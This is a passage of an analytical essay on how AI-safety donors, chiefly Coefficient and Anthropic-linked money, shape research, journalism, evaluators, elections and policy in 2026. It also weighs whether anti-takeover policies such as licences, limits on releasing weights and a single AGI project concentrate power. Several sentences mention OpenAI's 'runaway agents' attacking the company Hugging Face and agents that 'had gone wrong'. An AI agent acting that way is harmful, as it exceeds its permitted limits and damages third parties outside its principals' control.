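Cremer and Kemp have given the best-known account of criticising the field from inside. Cremer wrote that the published version of their 2021 paper on democracy and existential risk was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Senior scholars told them privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose the chance of money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. By Cremer's account, some people tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Others thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

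Some reviewers had said the paper's criticism was wrong because the community already welcomed disagreement and had no dominant approach. After publication, William MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear what had happened. He said he would be excited to fund or otherwise encourage thorough criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and invited anyone who wanted money for such work to contact him.

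This is testimony from one side of a dispute. Cremer names no grant that a donor refused, and she says that she and Kemp don't know whether the scholars' fears were justified. But fear can silence people even when donors would never punish them. MacAskill's offer was open to anyone and may have reassured some critics, but we can't tell from one person's comment how other funders would treat a critic. We also can't tell from one case how common the problem is, because critics who gave up published no paper and those who had no trouble had little reason to write about it.

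An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they had ever held back a criticism for fear of losing money. Coefficient could also let an outsider check whether it rejects its public critics more often than other applicants with equally good proposals. Transformer published a long article on the field's insularity while Coefficient was its main funder, which is a small piece of evidence in Coefficient's favour.

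A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one person's anonymous account, but the pressure is more direct and stronger than anything Cremer describes, because an employer can forbid its staff to publish a paper, while a donor can usually only decline to fund the next one.

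### Who gets the grants?

American institutions have received some of the largest grants. Open Philanthropy committed about $110 million in total to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and Redwood. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. METR, for example, has hired former Coefficient and Longview staff.

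A field like this can form even if grantmakers and employers don't dislike strangers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet anyone else. Suppose a grantmaker needs two hours to check a familiar applicant and ten to check a stranger, and half of each group deserve a grant. An hour spent on familiar applicants then finds five times as many good projects as an hour spent on strangers. A grantmaker who is short of time would be right to consider strangers only after running out of familiar applicants, or if the strangers' projects were much better.

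In 2026 this became an argument about the money from Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument is that money given out quickly goes to organisations with established reputations, because funders ask whether they can verify a person through channels they already trust, when they should ask whether the work is good. On this view, people in Lagos, Nairobi or Jakarta who draft governance proposals without a salary or a well-known employer will miss out. The proposed remedy is to judge their work directly and to send out scouts, as sports clubs do.

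No figures directly support this argument, but other numbers make it plausible. If nearly $10 billion reached AI safety and 60 grantmakers had to distribute it, each would be responsible for over $160 million. Even over several years, they could hardly distribute that much without making large grants to organisations they already know. Anthropic's employees can bypass these grantmakers, but people choosing for themselves also tend to start with charities they have heard of.

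According to an organiser who ran a talent search among Brazilian students, experimental projects started in several poorer countries when money was plentiful, but many slowed down or stopped after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some people had left by the time new money came because their families relied on their income. If that is typical, short grants exclude poorer applicants even when the selection is fair.

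The same organiser cautions funders that the most talented people might have found opportunities abroad anyway. Others, the organiser says, became convinced of the dangers of AI, emigrated for a fellowship and ended up making AI more capable at a company. A grant meant to build up the field in Brazil could therefore move a researcher from Brazil to California.

The field's training programmes have also become much harder to get into. Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as selective as Harvard. A programme that turns away so many people can't admit everyone who would be good at the work, so the signs of promise its selectors look for matter more than they used to.

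### Did other funders change the balance?

Humanity AI's founders want to reduce wealthy developers' influence over AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation's launch statement, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, describes members that support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. Longtermist donors leave most of these subjects to other funders.

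The coalition's promised $500 million comes to $100 million a year. Transformer puts Coefficient's grants for work on transformative AI at more than $205 million over roughly two years, which is about the same rate. But Jacobin reports that Coefficient gave at least $245 million in 2025 alone. If that is right, the coalition has promised less than half as much per year. Coefficient's public records have been incomplete before, so Jacobin's higher figure may well be more accurate.

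The coalition's joint spending has lagged behind its promises. Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, reports that by May 2026 it had awarded $8 million from its common fund to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call that summer. The plan also includes separate grants by members, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Members might have made some of those grants without the coalition, because large foundations were already funding work on AI and society.

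For someone who studies AI and wages, the coalition is still an improvement, because a rejection from Coefficient no longer has to mean changing subjects. It helps less if a project combines bias with loss of control, because the researcher may now have to persuade one of the two funders that the work doesn't belong with the other. It also does little for the people in Lagos and Nairobi, since its members are American foundations whose stated aim, according to Fast Company Middle East, is to give ordinary Americans a say.

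The limited balance in funding may not last. If Anthropic's employees gave nearly $10 billion to AI safety, that would be about 20 times what Humanity AI has promised to spend over five years.

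## Do AI-risk donors buy influence over government?

Donors who fund researchers also fund many of the experts whom officials consult. To show that this buys influence, a critic needs to find a payment, something the recipient did because of it, and a decision that officials would otherwise have made differently. Payments are usually easy to find, but hardly anyone has documented a changed decision.

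Under American law, a charity may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits, so donors who care about policy often pay for government fellows, think tanks, journalism and the testing of AI models. Their election money mostly goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

### Fellows and think tanks

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows worked for lawmakers negotiating AI legislation. Horizon says it doesn't promote particular policies and that the host office directs each fellow's work.

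A dozen people are very few beside the thousands who work for Congress, but hardly any offices had an AI specialist in 2023, so a free one could have mattered a lot. Nobody seems to have traced a clause in a law to a Horizon fellow, though Congress has passed no broad AI law where such a clause might appear. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped to pay for congressional AI fellows, through a scientific association.

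The critics have a better case with RAND, a research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, as many AI-risk researchers wanted.

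This case includes a payment, an action and a decision, but it isn't clear that the payment changed the decision. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House, so officials would probably have listened to him anyway. But Open Philanthropy had also paid for the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded in 2019, so its money may have helped make him someone officials listened to. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

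### Journalism grants

Coefficient has made two grants worth $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting.

That answer covers donors' interference in stories but not who receives the grants. If Tarbell's applicants already worry about an AI takeover, its grants will produce more stories about takeover even if no donor reads a draft. Comparing Tarbell's fellows with other technology reporters in the same newsrooms would show how large the effect is. Nobody has yet connected a fellow's story to an official's decision.

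### Sacks and the White House memo

In September 2026, Trump's allies combined links like these into one accusation. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks put groups linked to effective altruism in his "Doomer Industrial Complex" because they push for regulation that could handicap the United States. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

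Sacks had been making a narrower charge against Anthropic for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him in May 2025 saying that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Anthropic exaggerated them for a reason. By October he was accusing the company of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect an established firm. His argument runs roughly like this:

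1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Frightened officials create an agency that must approve new models.
3. Anthropic can afford the cost and delay, but start-ups can't.
4. So Anthropic ends up with fewer competitors.

The third step is plausible, and it would be a problem even if Anthropic were completely sincere. The first step is harder to establish, because a company would give the same warnings whether it was frightened or scheming. Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, which suggests that his fear at least predates the company.

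Anthropic also hasn't gained much influence over government so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' citizenship and had to block everybody, after what it describes as about 90 minutes' warning.

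The White House memo on effective altruism is weaker evidence. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it came from a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser writes that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". He or she also names Amodei among the people who built their network and calls his family ties "The Anthropic knot".

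The family tie is real, since Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky. But other people founded the movement, and both Amodeis say they aren't effective altruists. That denial deserves a little scepticism, because AFP's article in Khaleej Times describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. The adviser also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them to Dario Amodei. None of this is evidence that a donor paid for a policy.

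### Was the slowdown campaign planned?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleges that effective altruists used an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face to win public support for a campaign to slow AI development. The table shows how well the evidence supports the newspaper's main claims.

| Event in 2026 | Link that the Review reports | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
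| 23 July: Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduce AI bills in Congress | Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's | Companies can't give to federal candidates, so this must be money from employees or a company PAC. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one |
| 28 July: 1,300 laboratory employees sign an open letter | Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, helped to organise it and have ties to effective altruism | Guidelight's two leaders had both worked at OpenAI, so they had simpler ways to know laboratory staff |
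| 26 August: METR and Redwood report on the attack | Several of the investigators have worked for effective-altruist groups | OpenAI had already disclosed the attack itself |
| September: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his post, and Encode's top lawyer shared the post almost at once | Coxon clearly arranged publicity, but that doesn't connect him to the earlier events |
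| 12 September: Amodei calls for a slower pace | Three rival chief executives endorsed his essay within hours | The rivals would have to be part of the plan, or simply agree with him |

Some of the smaller links are even weaker. The Review connects Page Hedley of Guidelight with Sam Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director at Longview, which received FTX money, but Hedley joined Longview in 2024, two years after FTX collapsed. His colleague Steven Adler once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes faster technological progress. That would be an unusual background for someone campaigning for a slowdown. The Review also describes Jaan Tallinn as leading the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of its five founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has been much more prominent in running it.

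Shared donors are weak evidence because they are so common in this field. Suppose that Coefficient funds three quarters of AI safety groups and picks each one independently. The chance that two groups both get its money is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, without any plan. Even if groups with a secret plan always shared a donor, finding a shared donor would multiply the odds of a plan by only

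1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8

Someone who began with odds of 1 to 20 should move to about 1 to 11. They shouldn't multiply by 1.8 again for each further tie, because people who share a funder also tend to share employers, forums and friends.

The Coxon episode is the Review's best evidence. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so the people who shared his post within 15 minutes had probably heard about it beforehand. It seems likely that he and a few allies planned his announcement. Advocates of all kinds do this, and the employees' letter named the two nonprofits that supported it. To show a plan that began in July, the Review would need messages, a schedule, or a grant that depended on someone's resignation, and it has published nothing of the sort.

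### Do METR's donors compromise it?

Government officials rely on METR for technical facts. For example, METR's Chris Painter testified to the Senate in September 2026 about AI agents that had gone wrong (Shapira links to the testimony in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*). If donors have compromised METR, they could use it to mislead Congress.

The writer Kevin Bass made that charge in a post with nearly 5 million views. According to Protos, Bass claims that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which support METR. METR then reviews Anthropic's models favourably, he claims, which makes the shares more valuable. Protos says it hasn't checked whether this is true.

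Only the first link is well supported, since Moskovitz confirms that his foundation holds all of the couple's Anthropic shares. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares didn't go to Coefficient. The latest tax filing by Good Ventures doesn't mention Anthropic, but it groups private investments together, so the shares could be among them. Protos gives figures for Coefficient's grants to Tarbell but cites no grant from Coefficient to METR, so the only evidence for that link, the most important one, is Bass's claim. Testing the claim about favourable reviews would require comparing them with METR's reviews of other companies.

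METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It also says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos annualizes this to $142 million, which is misleading because a single commitment can cover several years.

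Even if every link held, the financial incentive would be small. Forbes put the couple's stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Suppose a kind review raised that value by 1 percent, the foundation gave away 5 percent of its gain each year, and METR received a twentieth of that. METR would get

$965 billion × 0.01 × 0.008 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ $190,000 a year

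That is a poor reason to risk a reputation that has just attracted $71 million.

METR has stronger reasons than its funding to go easy on Anthropic. Its staff come from the same small community as Anthropic's, and it can investigate a company in depth only if the company lets it in. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks of access to its employees and internal transcripts. An evaluator that hopes to be let in again has a motive to soften its criticism, whoever its donors are.

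Sacks wants professional auditors to replace the nonprofits. According to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of Washington Post reporting, Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consultancy Accenture soon after Sacks questioned METR's independence. Accenture has no roots in effective altruism. But if Anthropic pays Accenture, the firm will risk losing a client whenever it delivers bad news, a more direct conflict of interest than any in Bass's chain. Funding evaluators through a levy on all AI companies, and having a public body choose them, would avoid both problems.

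### Who spent more on the midterms?

Two networks fought over AI policy in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table uses results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

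| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54M | Over $63M, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| New York's 12th District primary | $8M against Alex Bores | $15M for Alex Bores |

The table shows $117 million of AI money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that found $79 million in House and Senate races. The difference is probably overheads, state races and issue advertisements that don't count as election spending.

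Anthropic's part is also hard to determine. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the company's money went to elections. That condition has limited effect, because if the nonprofit uses Anthropic's money for research and advertising about policy, it can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

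Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links the network's nonprofit arm to an anonymous account called "Doomers are dumb", which appeared ten days after the nonprofit filed its founding papers. The timing is suspicious, but anyone unconvinced by the Stanford Review's timeline has the same reason to want more evidence here.

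The safety side spent about as much on AI policy as its main opponent, and possibly more, but technology investors gave much more in total across all causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Together that is about nine times Public First's total, although little of Musk's money had to do with AI rules, and he had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

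Lobbying is harder to compare because companies don't report how much of it concerns AI risk. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta probably spent most of that on other subjects, but a company that spends that much can easily assign a few lobbyists to an AI bill.

### What did the election money buy?

Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI, lost his primary even though his supporters in this fight outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Leading the Future didn't gain much from his defeat either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

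Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate means little, because most of the candidates it backed in the general election held safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's allies took a risk in South Carolina's Senate race, where they spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

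Public First can cite the election to Congress of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. But both men might have won without the money, since Democrats did very well everywhere on election night and two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

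The money may do more to stop laws than to pass them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 of the 100 senators, and the vote of a grateful senator in a safe seat counts as much as any other.

### Resistance in Washington, laws in the states

Federal AI policy in 2026 suggests that the AI-risk donors' network does not control the government. In March the administration published a policy framework that called on Congress to override state AI laws. In May Trump was about to sign an order that his staff had spent months negotiating, which would have put AI models through an extended government review. According to Mint, Sacks talked him out of it in a last-minute call, which surprised and annoyed the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Sacks was an investor in AI start-ups who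 opposes the AI-risk donors, and his call is the best-documented case of one person changing federal AI policy.

These donors still have some influence, despite losing an argument with Trump. His administration has taken up some of the safety advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates themselves aside, World Journal reports. In Congress, senators from both parties were negotiating before the election over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. If it passes in 2027, donors will deserve some credit because they paid people to develop such ideas when few politicians were interested. OpenAI's runaway agents and voters who dislike data centres will also have helped it pass, and nobody will be able to say how much each contributed.

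AI-risk donors' influence on legislation is easier to trace in the states than in Washington. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored a strict California bill by Wiener. The governor vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder one, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. One of its sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill) was Encode, which receives money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The law also needed the approval of an elected legislature and a governor who had already shown that he could refuse.

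These donors had less to do with other state laws. Colorado's addresses discrimination by algorithms, a subject from AI ethics. Smith (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that Sacks has dismissed such rules as "ideological meddling". If Congress overrides state laws, it could remove both Colorado's rules on bias and California's on catastrophe, and the AI-ethics and AI-safety camps would both lose.

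## Would policies against AI takeover put power in fewer hands?

Funding from donors worried about AI takeover has led to few laws so far, but the policies they favour could change who controls AI if governments adopted them. A rule that lets an agency block dangerous models gives power to the agency, whoever campaigned for it. Richard Ngo, who first made this argument while working at OpenAI, thinks outsiders often judge such policies by their effect on the balance of power, even when there are good arguments for them.

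### Ngo's three claims

1. The AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its motives.
2. The rest of the world defends itself strongly against groups that seem to be gaining power, including groups with good intentions.
3. As AI becomes more important, the struggles over who controls it will become fiercer, so strategies that depend on gaining power will succeed or fail on a larger scale.

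Ngo's examples of power-seeking include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. They also include keeping research and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) secret. He accepts that nobody achieves much without some of this. But he thinks the AI safety movement does more of it than most advocacy movements because its members judge actions by their consequences, believe that time is short, and concentrate on winning over elites.

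To support the second claim, he cites attacks on billionaire funding, suspicion about whose values AI will follow, and the rise of a movement for openly published AI. The White House memo on effective altruism fits the pattern. The third claim has also held up fairly well. In May 2026, for example, a phone call from David Sacks to Trump undid months of work on an order to review AI models.

Ngo suggests two main remedies. The first is for the community to gain legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to keep power spread out. The second is to care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since events will probably convince them of the danger anyway. He also warns against seeing it as your job to *ensure* that AI goes well, because people who do will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. Transformer's *The AI safety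 movement needs normies* makes the related complaint that the movement raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

Other people in the field replied that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. He answered that most people already expect companies to seek power and distrust them for it. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't settle what governments should do. If safety groups lose influence over AI policy, the companies will probably gain much of it.

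Another reply is that asking a government to restrict AI gives little power to the person who asks. Ngo disagrees, because many proposed rules would let people from AI safety decide which models are allowed. Whether they would depends on who staffs the agency. The hardest proposal for the community to defend is an old one associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that someone should build a safe AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Defenders say the institute's researchers never wanted to govern the world. But whoever had such a system could overrule every government on at least one subject, and outsiders would have to trust them not to go further.

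Ngo (2025), in the talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, describes the dispute as one between two fears. Some people fear anarchy, in which AI lets a few terrorists or a reckless company do enormous damage, so they want central control. Others fear that central control of AI will be the disaster. Ngo associates the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans. In the long public discussion of the talk, a commenter objected that many people on the left already fear that AI will concentrate corporate power. Ngo agreed about corporations, but said that people inside government find it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

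### What each policy does to control

The policies differ a good deal in whom they empower.

| Policy | Who gains control | Who loses it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for large models | The agency, and companies that can afford to comply | Start-ups, and developers who publish their models | Exemptions for small models, published reasons, appeals to a court |
| Limits on releasing weights | Companies that sell access to closed models | Independent researchers, small companies, users abroad | Access for outside researchers, or release after a delay |
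| A single AGI project | The project and the governments behind it | Rival companies and excluded countries | Kill switches, divided weights, large majorities for major decisions |
| Wide surveillance | Police and intelligence agencies | Nearly everybody else | Expiry dates, independent review, public reports |
| A coordinated slowdown | The companies that agree on the pace | Customers, and rivals outside the agreement | Public supervision, a narrow exemption from competition law |

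### Licences

Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs an agency's approval to train or release a model above a certain size. Suppose complying costs $20 million. That is 20 percent of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year, but 0.1 percent for a company that spends $20 billion. Exempting smaller models spares the start-up this expense for a while. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the agency will eventually have to either lower the threshold, which would require small companies to get licenses, or keep it where it is and miss dangerous models.

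The agency's discretion could matter more than the fee. The American government can already disrupt an AI company at short notice, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A licence would give officials regular chances to do this, and a president could use the licensing process against a company that had criticised him. Ngo therefore thinks an agency with a simple veto isn't enough, and wants checks and balances closer to those of a constitution.

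Licensing centralises power much less than a single project does, because it still leaves several companies with advanced models. A disclosure law like California's centralises power even less, because companies don't need approval for their models.

### Limits on releasing weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and the company can't recall the weights. Keeping the weights private prevents this, but then everyone else has to use the model on the company's terms.

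Commenters on Ngo's talk disagreed about whether that counts as concentrated power. One pointed out that AI image tools let everybody make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, which few people could do before. Another replied that OpenAI could withdraw the ability whenever it liked. Both were right, because many people can use a closed model while one company keeps control of it.

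The business market for language models is already concentrated. According to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through paid APIs. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl index would be at least 3 × (0.88 ÷ 3)², or 0.26, above the 0.18 threshold for high concentration. The 88 percent figure leaves out companies that run published models on their own computers, and limits on releasing weights would push many of those companies into this market.

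The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restricting access. It runs roughly like this:

1. Restrictions are hard to enforce, because the knowledge and computing power needed to build a given model become cheaper and more widely available.
2. While they last, they leave society dependent on a few models, so a single flaw or break-in can cause failures everywhere.
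3. They also leave fewer people able to study the models and build defences.
4. So governments should concentrate on resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whichever model it comes from.

For example, a government could help hospitals patch their software, or make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures work no matter which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

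*Reframing AI Loss of Control* supports the second step, warning that a failure in one of the big services could cause correlated failures across many companies. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 2 percent chance that they all fail together. If the hospitals are split among ten models with independent flaws, the chance that all ten models fail is practically zero, though the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

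Ten models are clearly safer for hospitals. But if the danger is someone using a flawed model to make a pandemic virus, one bad model is enough, so the 18 percent is what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore persuasive about accidents and ordinary cyberattacks, but less so about an attack that society couldn't recover from, if AI makes such an attack possible.

A government could restrict only the most capable models and allow their release a year or two later, once others have had time to prepare. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* accepts that some spread of the technology may be good because it makes power less concentrated. The delay would still leave the newest models with a few companies, which is a serious drawback if AI improves quickly.

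### One project or several?

Some proposals would merge the West's efforts to build AGI into one project, probably with close ties to the American government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several projects and criticises centralisation. This criticism comes from within longtermism, since Forethought is a research nonprofit whose staff include William MacAskill.

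A single project would have no Western competitors to race, which might leave more time for safety. But governments could also restrain a race between several companies with regulation, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's models. China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects and speeding up. The United States could pause at the most dangerous moment if the merger gave it a larger lead, but a government that had merged the projects to beat China would find a pause hard to defend.

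The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but spies would try harder to get in.

The effect on power is easier to predict. No competing Western project would have comparable models, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose misconduct. The rest of the world would probably get worse AI services, since the project wouldn't have to compete for customers. A president would also find it easier to work closely with one project than with five. The government could let private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and it could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But a later government could drop these rules, whereas companies with rivals have to compete to survive.

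Forethought concludes very tentatively that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

### An international monopoly

MacAskill prefers an international AGI project to an American one, though he isn't confident. His plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat served American interests while giving other countries a meaningful role, but accepts that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses.

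The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all training of the most advanced models outside the project. The project would divide its equity, and with it the votes, as follows:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that agree to stop training such models | 10% |
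| For sale to other countries and companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could block a major decision. Four of the smaller founders would hold about 7.5 percent of the votes on average, so this rule protects them a lot.

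The two-thirds voting rule may protect them much less, because companies can buy equity but can't vote. If companies bought all of the 23 percent, and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 percent. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the founders' rule would restrain it.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would make an American seizure harder, but the project has to unlock the weights to run the model. Once it does, the other founders would depend on the kill switches, which the United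 States might have found a way to disable.

The plan would also leave most people with very little influence. The founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population but would hold 67 percent of the equity. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened to the rest of the world, and only that project could decide whether to give power back. This might be why he accepts so much injustice. An egalitarian who expects slower progress has much less reason to accept the plan.

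### Surveillance

The case for wide surveillance is based on the fear that technology will one day let almost anyone kill millions of people. In 2019 Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to anything suspicious. He presented this as a possible response to a technology that would otherwise destroy civilisation, but acknowledged that it could also make tyranny easier.

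Such a system would produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in 10 million, or 800 people worldwide, is planning a catastrophic attack, and the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It would then flag 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every real attacker. The officials who decided which of them to investigate would have great power over innocent people.

Dividing the system among many agencies wouldn't necessarily help. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six AI systems, including number-plate cameras, facial recognition vans and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It found that fragmented systems, like centralised ones, can support authoritarianism, and that their fragmentation lets them escape oversight. None of the six exists to prevent a global catastrophe, but a system designed to do so would probably use similar tools.

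*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems should shut down automatically after a set time, that independent boards should be able to revoke their authorisation, and that the state should have to report how it uses AI. An expiry date is only a modest protection, since legislatures often renew emergency powers. Monitoring fewer people would be safer. Inspecting large data centres and orders for dangerous DNA would affect thousands of organisations instead of eight billion people, though it would miss an attacker who needed neither.

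### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development would require much less of ordinary people. Protesters have demanded that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does, according to Transformer, and in September Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate. A company that makes this promise gives up little until its rivals make it too. Each company then needs a way to check that the others have stopped.

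Competition law is the obvious obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel. American courts have been unsympathetic to the defense that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

There are good reasons for this legal suspicion. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead of its nearest follower. If everybody stops for six months, the leader keeps its full lead, saves the cost of training a new model and goes on selling the old one. If only the most advanced developers stop, the follower can halve the gap. A slowdown that binds only the leaders could therefore spread power more widely, but it would also give them less time to work on safety before others caught up, so they would probably want to include the followers.

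Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, provided that companies published them, let officials attend the talks and never discussed prices. Alternatively, the government could limit the pace of AI development by law. Companies would then not need to agree with each other, and voters could replace the people who set the limit. But this would move power from companies to the state, which is what people who fear centralised government most want to avoid.

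### The longtermist answer

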